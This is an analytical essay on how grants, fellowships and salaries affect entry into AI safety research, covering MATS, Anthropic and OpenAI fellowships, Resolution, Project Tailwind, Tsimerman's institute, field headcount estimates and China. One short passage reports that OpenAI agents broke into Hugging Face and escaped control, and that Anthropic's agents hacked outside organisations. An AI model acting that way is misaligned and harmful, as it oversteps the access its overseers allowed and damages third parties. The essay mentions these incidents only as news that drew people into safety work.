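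Individual replies to the 2024 survey varied just as much. One person probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. Another had left a machine learning engineering job and thought staying might have led to more progress in engineering. 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though answering "possibly" requires little confidence.

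Like Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, this one probably over-represents people who succeeded. MATS warns that a later survey, with 123 replies, also over-represents engaged and successful alumni and should be read as an upper bound. These respondents mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV rather than with teaching them skills. That weakens the case that the programme enlarged the field, because a fellow with a stronger CV may get a job that another capable applicant would otherwise have had, leaving the number of safety researchers unchanged.

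MATS also reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. For those who finished before 2026, the share is 75%. Both shares are high, but they include independent researchers on grants, and a programme that selects committed people this strictly would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group, since mentors had wanted them too.

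### Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The stipend is more than three times what MATS paid per week in summer 2026, although MATS also provided housing and food. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

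Not everyone on Anthropic's programme enters AI safety research, as there are separate tracks for economics and policy, machine learning engineering, and reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards). Fellows mostly use publicly available models and services instead of Anthropic's internal systems, and more than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public work. Fellows who aren't hired afterwards therefore usually have work to show another employer.

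OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, a pilot programme, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and let them work remotely or at desks in Berkeley. It welcomed social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July, so applicants could wait 12 weeks for a decision and then have only seven weeks to arrange leave or resign from a job.

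Companies also use fellowships to try out possible employees. The prospect of a job may attract strong engineers who would never apply to a charity, but also people who mainly want to work at Anthropic or OpenAI and would accept almost any subject to get there. MATS can't avoid this problem either, because many of its mentors work at the same companies.

SPAR, at the other extreme, is a remote programme that pays no stipend and can be done alongside a job or degree. It accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. Many people are therefore willing to do AI safety research part time without pay. But part-time work doesn't count as entry into the field, and few people could do the research full time for long without an income. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley aims to make full-time research possible by paying newcomers $8,400 a month for five months, and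 it does not require experience in AI safety.

### Who chooses the subject

Newcomers can only join the projects that mentors offer, so fellowships also influence which parts of AI safety grow. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentors' research themes advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorts them by topic. Garg, who had been applying for such positions mostly without success, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. These listings show what mentors want to supervise, which may differ from what applicants want to study or employers need.

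For summer 2026, MATS's empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI systems, had 1,683 applicants, 107 of whom received an offer (about 16 applicants per offer). The policy and strategy track had 445 applicants, 17 of whom received an offer (about 26 per offer). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those who chose policy may have received their offer for other work. Even so, competition for policy places was not obviously weaker, and the large difference in places reflects the mentors MATS had chosen.

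Some people criticise the choice of subjects because they think the field needs other skills more. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are aimed at researchers, although people broadly agree that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

### What AI safety jobs pay

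Fellows who finish these programmes face a very uneven job market. The table converts fellowship stipends to yearly rates, although nobody receives them for a whole year. The salaries for companies, FAR.AI and METR (a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models) are approximate, because Kidd gave them from memory in the Cognitive Revolution interview.

| Position | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|
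| MATS fellow, summer 2027 | $83,000, plus housing and food |
| Astra fellow | $101,000 |
| Anthropic fellow | $200,000 |
| FAR.AI research scientist | $100,000–170,000 |
| MATS resident (6 to 24 months) | $155,000–285,000 |
| METR, most roles | Over $300,000 |
| Junior engineer at a leading AI company | $350,000 |

Kidd guessed that experienced members of companies' safety teams earn more than $1 million. Universities pay junior researchers far less, and even Open Philanthropy's and OpenAI's stipends for graduate students were only $40,000 and $75,000 a year, respectively. Government institutes can't offer company shares, which account for much of the pay gap at senior levels. The senior people the UK AI Security Institute recruited from AI companies presumably took a pay cut, so some researchers will accept less for a job they think is important.

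High company salaries bring people into AI safety because they remove the financial sacrifice. According to Kidd, a machine learning engineer who joins a company's safety team earns the same as colleagues who make its models more capable. The engineer doesn't need a grant, and the cost of changing subject that Myers measured in biology almost disappears. The prospect of such a job may also lead students to choose safety long before a company pays them.

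The same salaries make it hard for independent organisations and universities to keep people. In the 2024 survey, one former MATS fellow described plans to pause a PhD and join Anthropic, partly for the research and experience but also to build up savings. Such a move does not reduce the number of safety researchers, but a nonprofit or university loses someone who might have trained others, and the researcher now works for a company with a commercial interest in the results.

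Nonprofits can respond by paying more, as METR does, but each donation then funds fewer researchers. A $3 million grant could pay 20 researchers $150,000 each or 10 researchers $300,000 each. If competition with companies led a nonprofit to raise salaries from $150,000 to $300,000, its donors could double their spending without adding any researchers. The elasticity of entry would look low even though the extra money had kept existing staff from leaving.

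### More graduates than posts

A common objection to training programmes is that they prepare people for jobs that don't exist. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues for faster growth but provides some evidence for this objection. Applications from would-be fellows were rising by 80% a year and applications from mentors by 120%, while the number of people employed in AI safety research grew by only 25%. In January 2026 Kidd gave lower estimates for growth in applications, 40–70% for fellows and about 50% for mentors, but still estimated the field's growth at about 25%.

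A field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year creates 250 new posts in that year. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and if each had 120 places, it alone would train 360 people a year. Some of them would return to a doctorate or an existing job, and others would replace people who had left. But other fellowships also train people, and experienced engineers from outside the field apply for the same posts.

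*How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (Kidd, 2023) argued that the field would grow and that former fellows would start organisations that hired others. By 2026 Kidd was putting more emphasis on quality, telling The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and a clear need for staff but find few applicants good enough. Managers are so scarce that one person on an Anthropic safety team had 18 direct reports, so hiring managers want people who can soon supervise others, a skill that a three-month fellowship can hardly teach.

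That only partly answers the objection. It explains why employers still want more trained people, but it also means someone can finish a respected programme, become a competent researcher and still not be what employers are looking for. In the 2024 survey, 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help them.

Other critics worry that rapid growth lowers the quality of the field. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one said that the typical MATS fellow had steadily worsened and that half could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The essay's author replied that fellows' technical ability had consistently improved, citing mentors' ratings among other measures. MATS later found that the average rating had stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. This supports neither a steep decline nor a steady improvement, though mentors may judge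 each fellow by comparison with recent ones. The ratings also don't settle the argument, because the critic cared more about fellows' understanding of the risks than about their skill with experiments.

Donors also risk paying to train people who then help make AI more capable. Only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 was doing such work, although two more reported it after MATS had compiled the results. People who had left safety may also have been less willing to reply. In 2023 MATS Research argued that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical researchers working on capabilities. That ratio is MATS's own judgement, and it depends on the fellow staying in safety.

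There is more evidence now than in 2023 that former fellows will create jobs. About 10% of those who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety or security organisations. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, which a respondent to the 2024 survey said would not exist without MATS. New organisations can hire people whom established ones lack the capacity to supervise, but most need a donor or investor before they can pay anyone.

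## Large grants to found new institutes

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had existed for about a month. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, this was its largest AI safety grant so far. The maximum is more than four times the £27 million raised for Britain's Alignment Project, which funded 60 teams.

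If lack of money was the main thing holding back AI safety research, grants of this size should enlarge the field quickly. But new organisations also need founders, managers and senior researchers. If those people are scarce, the money may mostly move them from one employer to another.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The other six founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how AI models learn. All seven already worked on AI safety, so founding Resolution added none of them to the field. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus, but he did so before the grant.

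Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so the whole grant comes to $2 million to $4 million per person. That is likely much more than their salaries will cost, even though Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer.

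Much of the rest will presumably pay for computing. Resolution wants AI models to prove theorems and run experiments while people choose the problems and look for mistakes. If this works, the grant could produce much more safety research while adding few researchers. The elasticity of entry would then look very low, even though the grant had achieved what the donor wanted.

Resolution's research also requires senior people from several fields. One of its topics is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess work that is too hard to check directly. A theorist might prove that debate is safe when the systems have settled on their best strategies. But the proof is of little use if training never produces those strategies in practice, and it takes an expert on how models learn to find out whether it does. Irving and his colleagues think these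 specialists will make faster progress in one organisation than if they exchange ideas every six months.

Experienced researchers who can help found an organisation are already in short supply, and Resolution acknowledges that recruiting them may make the shortage worse. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and says this could unintentionally reduce their opportunities. The grant includes a small budget for supporting research elsewhere, which might pay for some junior posts.

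Senior researchers who join Resolution leave vacancies, but a former fellow can't immediately replace someone who ran a team. Irving's colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had run the Alignment Project, and their departure may help explain why the institute then said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

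- $200,000 to $2 million, over 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team.
- $2 million to $20 million, over 18 to 36 months, to launch an organisation and expand it.
- $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

Founders can apply for the next stage before finishing the current one, so someone whose idea is going well after three months can ask for the larger sum.

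The FTX Future Fund had also hoped that technology founders would start safety projects, but few did. Coefficient Giving is searching harder for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* mentions talent scouts, direct approaches, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. In the FAQ, Coefficient Giving also promises salaries high enough to compete for good people, and says that if pay is someone's main hesitation, it is "usually a solvable problem".

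How much Tailwind adds to the field will depend on where the founders come from. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Safety staff who did so would only be changing employer, while engineers who had worked on making models more capable would be new to the field. The call is also open to people who have built companies, complex hardware or secure software, many of whom have probably never worked on AI safety.

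Some applicants may do more good without founding a new organisation. Coefficient Giving recommends that they first talk to people already working on the problem, and it will consider paying for a new team inside an existing one. That would save the effort of hiring another set of managers.

It is too early to judge the results, but one older grant suggests that founders don't always need much experience. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving on a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that later became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A funder that looked only for proven leaders would have missed it, though this is a favourable example, since funders have less reason to talk about the student projects that failed.

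### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist, announced in July 2026 that he would join OpenAI's safety team. In September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's interview with Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, approving the grant 12 days after first discussing it. In November the institute was still looking for other donors.

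The institute wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If each one costs $250,000 a year, including an office and support staff, the first grant would last 16 months with 30 mathematicians and five months with 100. The larger target therefore depends on money the institute has not yet raised.

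Tsimerman had chosen to work on AI safety before he received the grant, so it did not cause his own entry. The grant may do more to bring other people into the field. At OpenAI he would have been one more researcher, but he can now offer jobs to dozens of mathematicians, many of them probably new to the subject.

Newcomers will need some training first. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans for seminars, working groups and guest lectures, much like those of a university department, to bring them up to date with existing theories. The first research semester begins in January. Newcomers will also need suitable problems to work on. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an August 2026 post by an academic mathematician, argued that many open problems in alignment theory are either badly defined or too hard, and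 another working mathematician agreed. If they are right, the institute needs people who can turn vague worries about AI into precise questions, as well as people who can answer those questions.

### Why mathematicians are moving

Mathematicians had at least three reasons to consider working on AI safety in 2026: better pay, AI's success at proving theorems, and growing concern about what AI might do.

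Pay can be a strong attraction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, has advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for theorists, and AI companies can offer more. In *Requiem for a Field?*, Peter Woit (2026) points out that a Fields medallist can expect a very well-paid university job with complete freedom, but that OpenAI pays a great deal more. Yet Tsimerman gave up the OpenAI job for a new nonprofit that is unlikely to match its pay. He had also planned to take leave from the University of Toronto, according to a Wall Street Journal profile translated by the Israeli newspaper Globes, so he was risking less than someone who resigns.

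If mathematicians chose jobs mainly for pay, most would go to AI companies and care little about which team they joined. Some seem to behave this way. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes leading researchers joining OpenAI without having thought for even five minutes about the risk of human extinction. They may want the money, access to the best models, or a way out of a profession they think is ending.

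AI's mathematical results have made a career in mathematics less attractive. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. Tsimerman had tried the problem without success, according to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026). He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do.

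Like the Soviet scientists outside Moscow, a mathematician who expects AI progress to eliminate university posts has few good alternatives, and so gives up less by changing subject. A given salary should therefore attract more people to AI safety than it would have a few years earlier, and a funder could mistake this effect of AI progress for the effect of its grants.

Most mathematicians, however, have not drawn Tsimerman's conclusion. Understanding AI interviewed about 20 in July, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal on the same day as Tsimerman, expected AI to take over technical details while people came up with new theories. So AI's success alone doesn't lead mathematicians to leave the field, let alone move into AI safety.

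Concern about the risks explains that choice better, and it often came before both the large grants and the most impressive proofs. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* reports that Mike Winer, a physicist, left a promising career for ARC in 2024 because he was afraid of what AI might do. When a visiting statistician told him that AI was solving in hours problems the statistician had expected to work on for years, Winer said that the same thing had happened to him and had hurt his pride, but that he was much more worried that he and everyone he knew would die.

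Tsimerman's concern had grown over about a decade. He changed his mind about how powerful AI would become after trying ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways that AI could lead to human extinction. He had also stopped supervising graduate students who weren't working on AI. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a programme called *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* in November and December 2025, partly in response to the many other mathematicians who wanted to contribute.

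The three causes are hard to separate completely because AI's success in mathematics is also evidence of its power, so the same proofs could make some mathematicians fear for their jobs and others for humanity. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that Tsimerman waited for years to see whether the technology would become as serious as some researchers claimed, then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself.

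On the whole, concern about risk seems to explain why these people chose safety research, and AI's recent success seems to explain why more of them are considering it now. Money mainly affects how many can do it full time. These conclusions are based on what a few prominent people told journalists, and people are unlikely to tell a journalist that they moved for the pay.

AI may also automate the work that new entrants take up. Astral Codex Ten recommends Tsimerman's institute to discouraged mathematicians partly because the work is "un-automatable", but Resolution's plan depends on automating much of the same kind of research.

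### Other prompts to enter in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. Tsimerman mentioned a recent escape by an OpenAI agent when he explained his move, but he had been worried for much longer. The attack may have mattered more to people who had thought of such events as science fiction. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* notes that Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked outside organisations.

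In November the career adviser 80,000 Hours published Rodriguez's *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, which urged people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She addressed people who already feared AI but worked on other causes, such as global health. If only a year remains to make a difference and changing jobs takes three months, each month of delay loses more than a tenth of the nine months left for useful work.

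The appeal could persuade people to enter without offering them a grant, but money was still a factor. Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders, and Rodriguez told readers that "serious money" was available for good projects. She also warned them to expect rejections and said that people reasonably often drop out once they see how much work the change takes. Those who succeed will mostly start in 2027.

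An increase in entry in 2027 will therefore have several possible causes, as the increase after ChatGPT did. Tracking the later careers of good applicants whom Tsimerman's institute can't afford to hire could help to distinguish between these causes.

### What grantmakers say is scarce

Many funders now think people are scarcer than money. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit unused for another year. Founders were also scarce, but grantmakers could find more by spending more time looking. Hazell, a former colleague, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did AI safety grantmaking full time. He had regularly seen proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess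 them, even though they seemed good enough to fund.

A lack of leaders can limit entry even when money is available. For example, if donors had $300 million a year and each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, they could pay 600 researchers. But if only 20 people could lead a team, and each could manage 15 researchers, the field could employ only 300. Five more leaders would raise that number to 375, while another $100 million would not change it.

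This scarcity also limits how quickly a funder can train new leaders. Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving had successfully hired grantmakers straight from university, but that it could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers for them.

Muehlhauser made his case while advertising jobs, and some readers doubted it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well, including MATS and METR. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations were waiting for Coefficient Giving to assess them, some wanted other donors, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. The shortage is therefore partly a result of how selective Coefficient Giving is.

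Marcus Abramovitch objected on different grounds, estimating that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is only about three organisations each. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker reasonably answered that this ratio was not very informative, because much of the job is bringing in people who don't yet work in the field. But Abramovitch also asked why talented grantmakers shouldn't lead projects themselves if money was so plentiful. Hazell partly agreed, writing that founding and expanding ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

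These appeals can mislead junior applicants. One commenter complained that organisations say they desperately need people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then reject nearly everyone. Organisations can need people and still reject most applicants, because the shortage is of leaders. But if they hire only experienced people, as Resolution plans to, the next group of leaders has fewer places to learn. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, instead recommends putting trainees at the centre of partnerships with industry and government, whose aims would include AI safety.

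### The risks of faster grants

Coefficient Giving has responded to its staff shortage by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In June 2026 Hazell wrote that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier, though he said this was only his impression.

Less investigation doesn't necessarily lead to worse grants. Tsimerman and Irving had long public records, and another three months of inquiries might have revealed little. Delay is also harmful if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may. The funder also says it will keep turning down many good proposals.

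The danger is greater when the founders are unknown or a mistake is hard to reverse. Staff may leave secure jobs to join a new institute that then fails. Coefficient Giving kept some control over Resolution by making $52 million conditional, but a condition that rewards successful hiring could tempt an organisation to lower its standards to grow. Tsimerman's institute will sometimes publish through blogs and lecture notes without peer review, which saves months but removes one check on a group of newcomers.

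Rapid growth could also change who enters the field. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter argued that the people with the best judgement about AI risk had seen the problem early, so average judgement would fall as more people joined. Another replied that the average might not matter if a few people with good judgement led the rest. That makes the choice of leaders even more important, but funders say they can't find leaders.

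Smaller grants would be a cheaper way to look for founders whose ideas work. For the price of Resolution, Coefficient Giving could give 80 founders $2 million each and stop supporting those whose ideas didn't work. But assessing 80 founders takes much more staff time than assessing one, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint.

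## Spending and headcount over time, and the contrast with China

Records of single programmes leave out most of the field. Field-wide totals could show whether the number of researchers rises with funding, but nobody has kept a continuous record of funding or headcount. The longest series therefore combines estimates by people who counted different things.

### What the totals count

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* covers the first years. It adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the danger of superintelligent AI to humanity's survival, including their strategy and outreach work, but leaves out mainstream computer science on related problems. It counts money in the year organisations spent it, so its 2015 total includes none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and its 2016 total includes only 37% of them.

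The amount awarded in a year can differ greatly from the amount spent. Open Philanthropy's AI safety awards in 2016 came to $6.56 million, by coincidence exactly the estimate for the whole field's spending that year. But about $5.6 million of those awards was the five-year grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley, which could have spent little of it by December.

Later estimates mostly count awards. An overview of the field's funding, last updated in January 2025, gives figures for 2023 that can be combined into a broad estimate of about $120 million. They include $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, $32 million for safety teams at four AI companies and $11 million for universities. The total also includes a little from smaller donors and leaves out $5 million that would otherwise be counted twice.

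A history of the field published in 2026 lists grants and government programmes worth $242 million for 2022 and 2023 combined, and $335 million since then, nearly all of it for 2024 and 2025. Nick Corvino, who wrote an October essay on Chinese AI safety for the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates annual Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million in 2026.

The headcounts come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which follows a similar 2022 estimate by the same author. They are in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time researchers as one.

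| Year | Spending | What the spending figure covers | Technical researchers (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of groups concerned with superintelligence | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same | – |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same | – |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast of the same | – |
| 2022 | $121 million | Grants and government programmes, yearly average for 2022–23 | About 300 |
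| 2023 | $120 million | Donors, company safety teams and universities | – |
| 2025 | $168 million | Grants and government programmes, yearly average for 2024–25 | About 600 |
| 2026 | $250–600 million | Western philanthropy only | – |

The field clearly spends far more than it did in 2016, but the rows don't form a consistent series. The figures for 2022 and 2023 match only by coincidence. Only the 2022 figure includes the £100 million that the British government announced for a taskforce in 2023, and only the 2023 figure includes company teams.

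### How solid is the doubling?

For the 2025 headcount, the author listed 70 technical organisations and looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The final number for each was "an intuitive guess". Readers thought some guesses were low. For example, the list gives Google DeepMind 30 FTE, but one commenter believed its safety team had more than 40 people.

The bigger problem is that the list gives each organisation the same size in every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put the real number at three or four at the end of 2016. A critic argued that the headcount's estimate for 2015, about 50 FTE, was too high for this reason, and its author agreed.

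The same assumption, that each organisation's size stays constant, affects estimates of recent growth. Organisations on the newer list that existed by the end of 2022 account for 386 FTE, well above the 300 estimated at the time. On that list alone, the field grew 56%, from 386 to 604. It appears to have doubled only when the 604 is compared with the earlier 300, which came from a list made in a different way. The 56% is also unreliable, because it counts only growth from new organisations and leaves out any hiring after 2022 at existing ones such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

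Those new organisations have 243 FTE, more than half of them at five organisations: the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Goodfire (29), Apollo Research (19) and Transluce (15). Philanthropy paid for only some of this headcount, since the AI Security Institute is a government body and Goodfire is a company that raised $50 million from investors. METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, so some of its staff were in the field before its founding date in the list.

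The list's count of policy and other non-technical staff rose faster, from about 100 to 500, but it is even looser. It includes 25 full-time-equivalent staff at one Cambridge research centre, though someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to the most advanced AI.

### An elasticity of almost anything

If the doubling is correct, the number of researchers rose by 100% between 2022 and 2025. Grants and government programmes rose by 38% from one two-year period to the next. The elasticity of entry is therefore 100 ÷ 38, or 2.6.

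On these figures, funding per researcher fell by nearly a third while AI companies were paying more and more for the same people. Companies may have taken over some of the cost, but a single entry affects the result more than any real change in the field. The British taskforce makes up about $125 million of the $242 million for 2022–23, and its $125 million was an announced budget for a new government body rather than grants to researchers. Without it, funding rose by 186%.

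| | Researchers up 100% (two lists) | Researchers up 56% (one list) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding up 38% (with the taskforce) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Funding up 186% (without it) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The same records can justify using either the top left or the bottom right figure, but a donor who believed the first would expect $1 million to achieve almost nine times as much as a donor who believed the second.

Part of the spending is calculated from the headcount, so better records would not solve the problem. The estimates for 2014 to 2017 use an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for each company researcher. The $32 million for company teams in 2023 comes from guessing the size of each team and multiplying by about twice the usual salary. If OpenAI had moved ten engineers to its safety team, the spending and headcount figures would both have risen, whatever the reason for the move.

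Nonprofits publish real accounts, but most of them also spend heavily on staff. Judging by their tax returns, wages were about 63% of expenses at MIRI and 30% at Redwood Research, not counting payroll taxes and benefits. Hiring more people raises spending, so spending and headcount will rise together whether money creates interest, follows it, or lets interested people act.

Some job moves instead lower the elasticity of headcount to spending, because they sharply raise estimated spending without adding anyone to the field. Around 2016, several important researchers left MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a researcher who makes such a move can cost roughly ten times as much as before.

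Advances in AI, such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022, can also raise both spending and headcount. If a new model led donors to give 50% more and separately raised the number of researchers by 20%, the apparent elasticity would be 0.4, even though the extra money had no effect on headcount.

### Money and papers by subject

Comparing research topics within the field should reduce this problem, because a new model reaches every part of the field at about the same time. If some topics got grants early and others late, one could check which grew first.

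The 2026 history that supplied the grant totals tries to do this. It sorts 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026 into 18 research directions and pairs them with counts of preprints found by keyword. For each direction, it calculates how many papers the grants would have produced at the field's average number of papers per dollar, then compares that with the actual number.

Interpretability had 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. The number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, with $1.04 million in recorded grants. In governance, grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and papers lagged behind. A simple reading is that researchers took up interpretability before donors did, while donors tried to build a governance field that few people worked in yet.

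The interpretability figure is unreliable. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research in November 2023, more than twice the history's total for the whole subject. Adding that grant alone lowers the ratio from 37 to about 11.

Company money matters even more. The 2025 headcount lists all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, and the overview of funding puts the full cost of an Anthropic employee at about $600,000 a year. Including one year of that team's cost, about $24 million, would bring the ratio below two. The new ratio would not be reliable either, because other subjects would also gain company money. But people working on interpretability were evidently being paid by employers, whose spending a list of grants leaves out.

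The grant records are sparse. They contain 79 entries worth $764 million, and some of those are a funder's total for a whole year. The FTX Future Fund alone made 76 AI grants in about four months. Only $177 million of Open Philanthropy's roughly $305 million appears as individual grants, so the subject of the rest is unknown. The history also shows no funding for evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) before 2024, although in 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to the team that became METR. Both run such tests.

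Nearly all the money for evaluations, about $97 million, appears in 2024 and 2025. More than a third of it is the five-year budget of Canada's institute, recorded all at once, which makes the funding look much more sudden than it was for people seeking jobs there.

Keyword counts are unreliable too, because they can include work from outside safety research. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but companies then adopted it for ordinary chatbots, and most of the newer papers probably come from people who have never thought of themselves as working on safety. In another search, dropping the bare word "interpretability" cut the count severalfold, because the word had matched so many general machine learning papers.

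Paper counts are a poor measure of governance research because policy researchers write briefings and reports, many of which never reach a preprint archive. The rise in grants also depends on the starting year. Open Philanthropy's $55 million for a policy centre at Georgetown in 2019 was three times the 2023 figure.

The history reports a much more detailed search for 2024 and 2025 than for earlier years, so an organisation that existed for eighteen months around 2012 is much less likely to appear in it than one that did so around 2024.

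The more useful figures come from a single combined search, which the author ran to avoid counting a paper under several subjects. It found 427 safety papers in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025, a ninefold rise in a period when the headcount at most doubled. If the listed researchers had written all of them, their output would have gone from 1.4 papers each to 6.3. AI tools have made writing faster, and some authors have no doubt learned to use safety vocabulary. Still, the most likely explanation is that most of the papers come from people the headcount misses, especially academics who spend part of their time on safety or don't work for anything called a safety organisation. A safety researcher at a university complained soon after the list came out that it missed such people.

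Many of those people have ordinary academic salaries and may never have applied to a safety funder, but a count of papers doesn't measure how many of them work mainly on safety.

### A country with few donors

China has advanced AI companies of its own, such as DeepSeek and ByteDance, and its researchers see the same progress as everyone else, but it mostly lacks philanthropy for AI safety. If progress in AI brought people into AI safety without help from donors, China should have a career path into the field much like the West's.

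Corvino thinks the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is material rather than ideological. When he lived in Beijing, he met many talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full time, but the only openings were a poorly funded doctoral track and a handful of posts. Graduates who cared about AI risk were still expected to find a "real" job. He writes that this concern, which can lead to a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, is "more of a hobby" in China. A participant in an online discussion of Chinese attitudes to AI safety said more bluntly that people knew what the problem was and just wanted to be paid to solve it.

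A lack of rich people doesn't explain the shortage. China has 539 billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion, about a quarter of what American billionaires own. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, less than 4% of the American total of $557 billion.

China also differs in who gives, with companies supplying 77% of donations and individuals 22%, whereas individuals gave 67% of the American total. Funding for AI safety in the West began with a few wealthy people who had an unusual interest in it, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. A company giving away shareholders' money has more reason to choose hospitals and schools, and in China health and education together received 62% of donations. About a tenth, or some $2 billion, went to scientific research. One per cent of that would be $20 million, enough to change a small field, but there are no figures for how much reaches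 AI safety.

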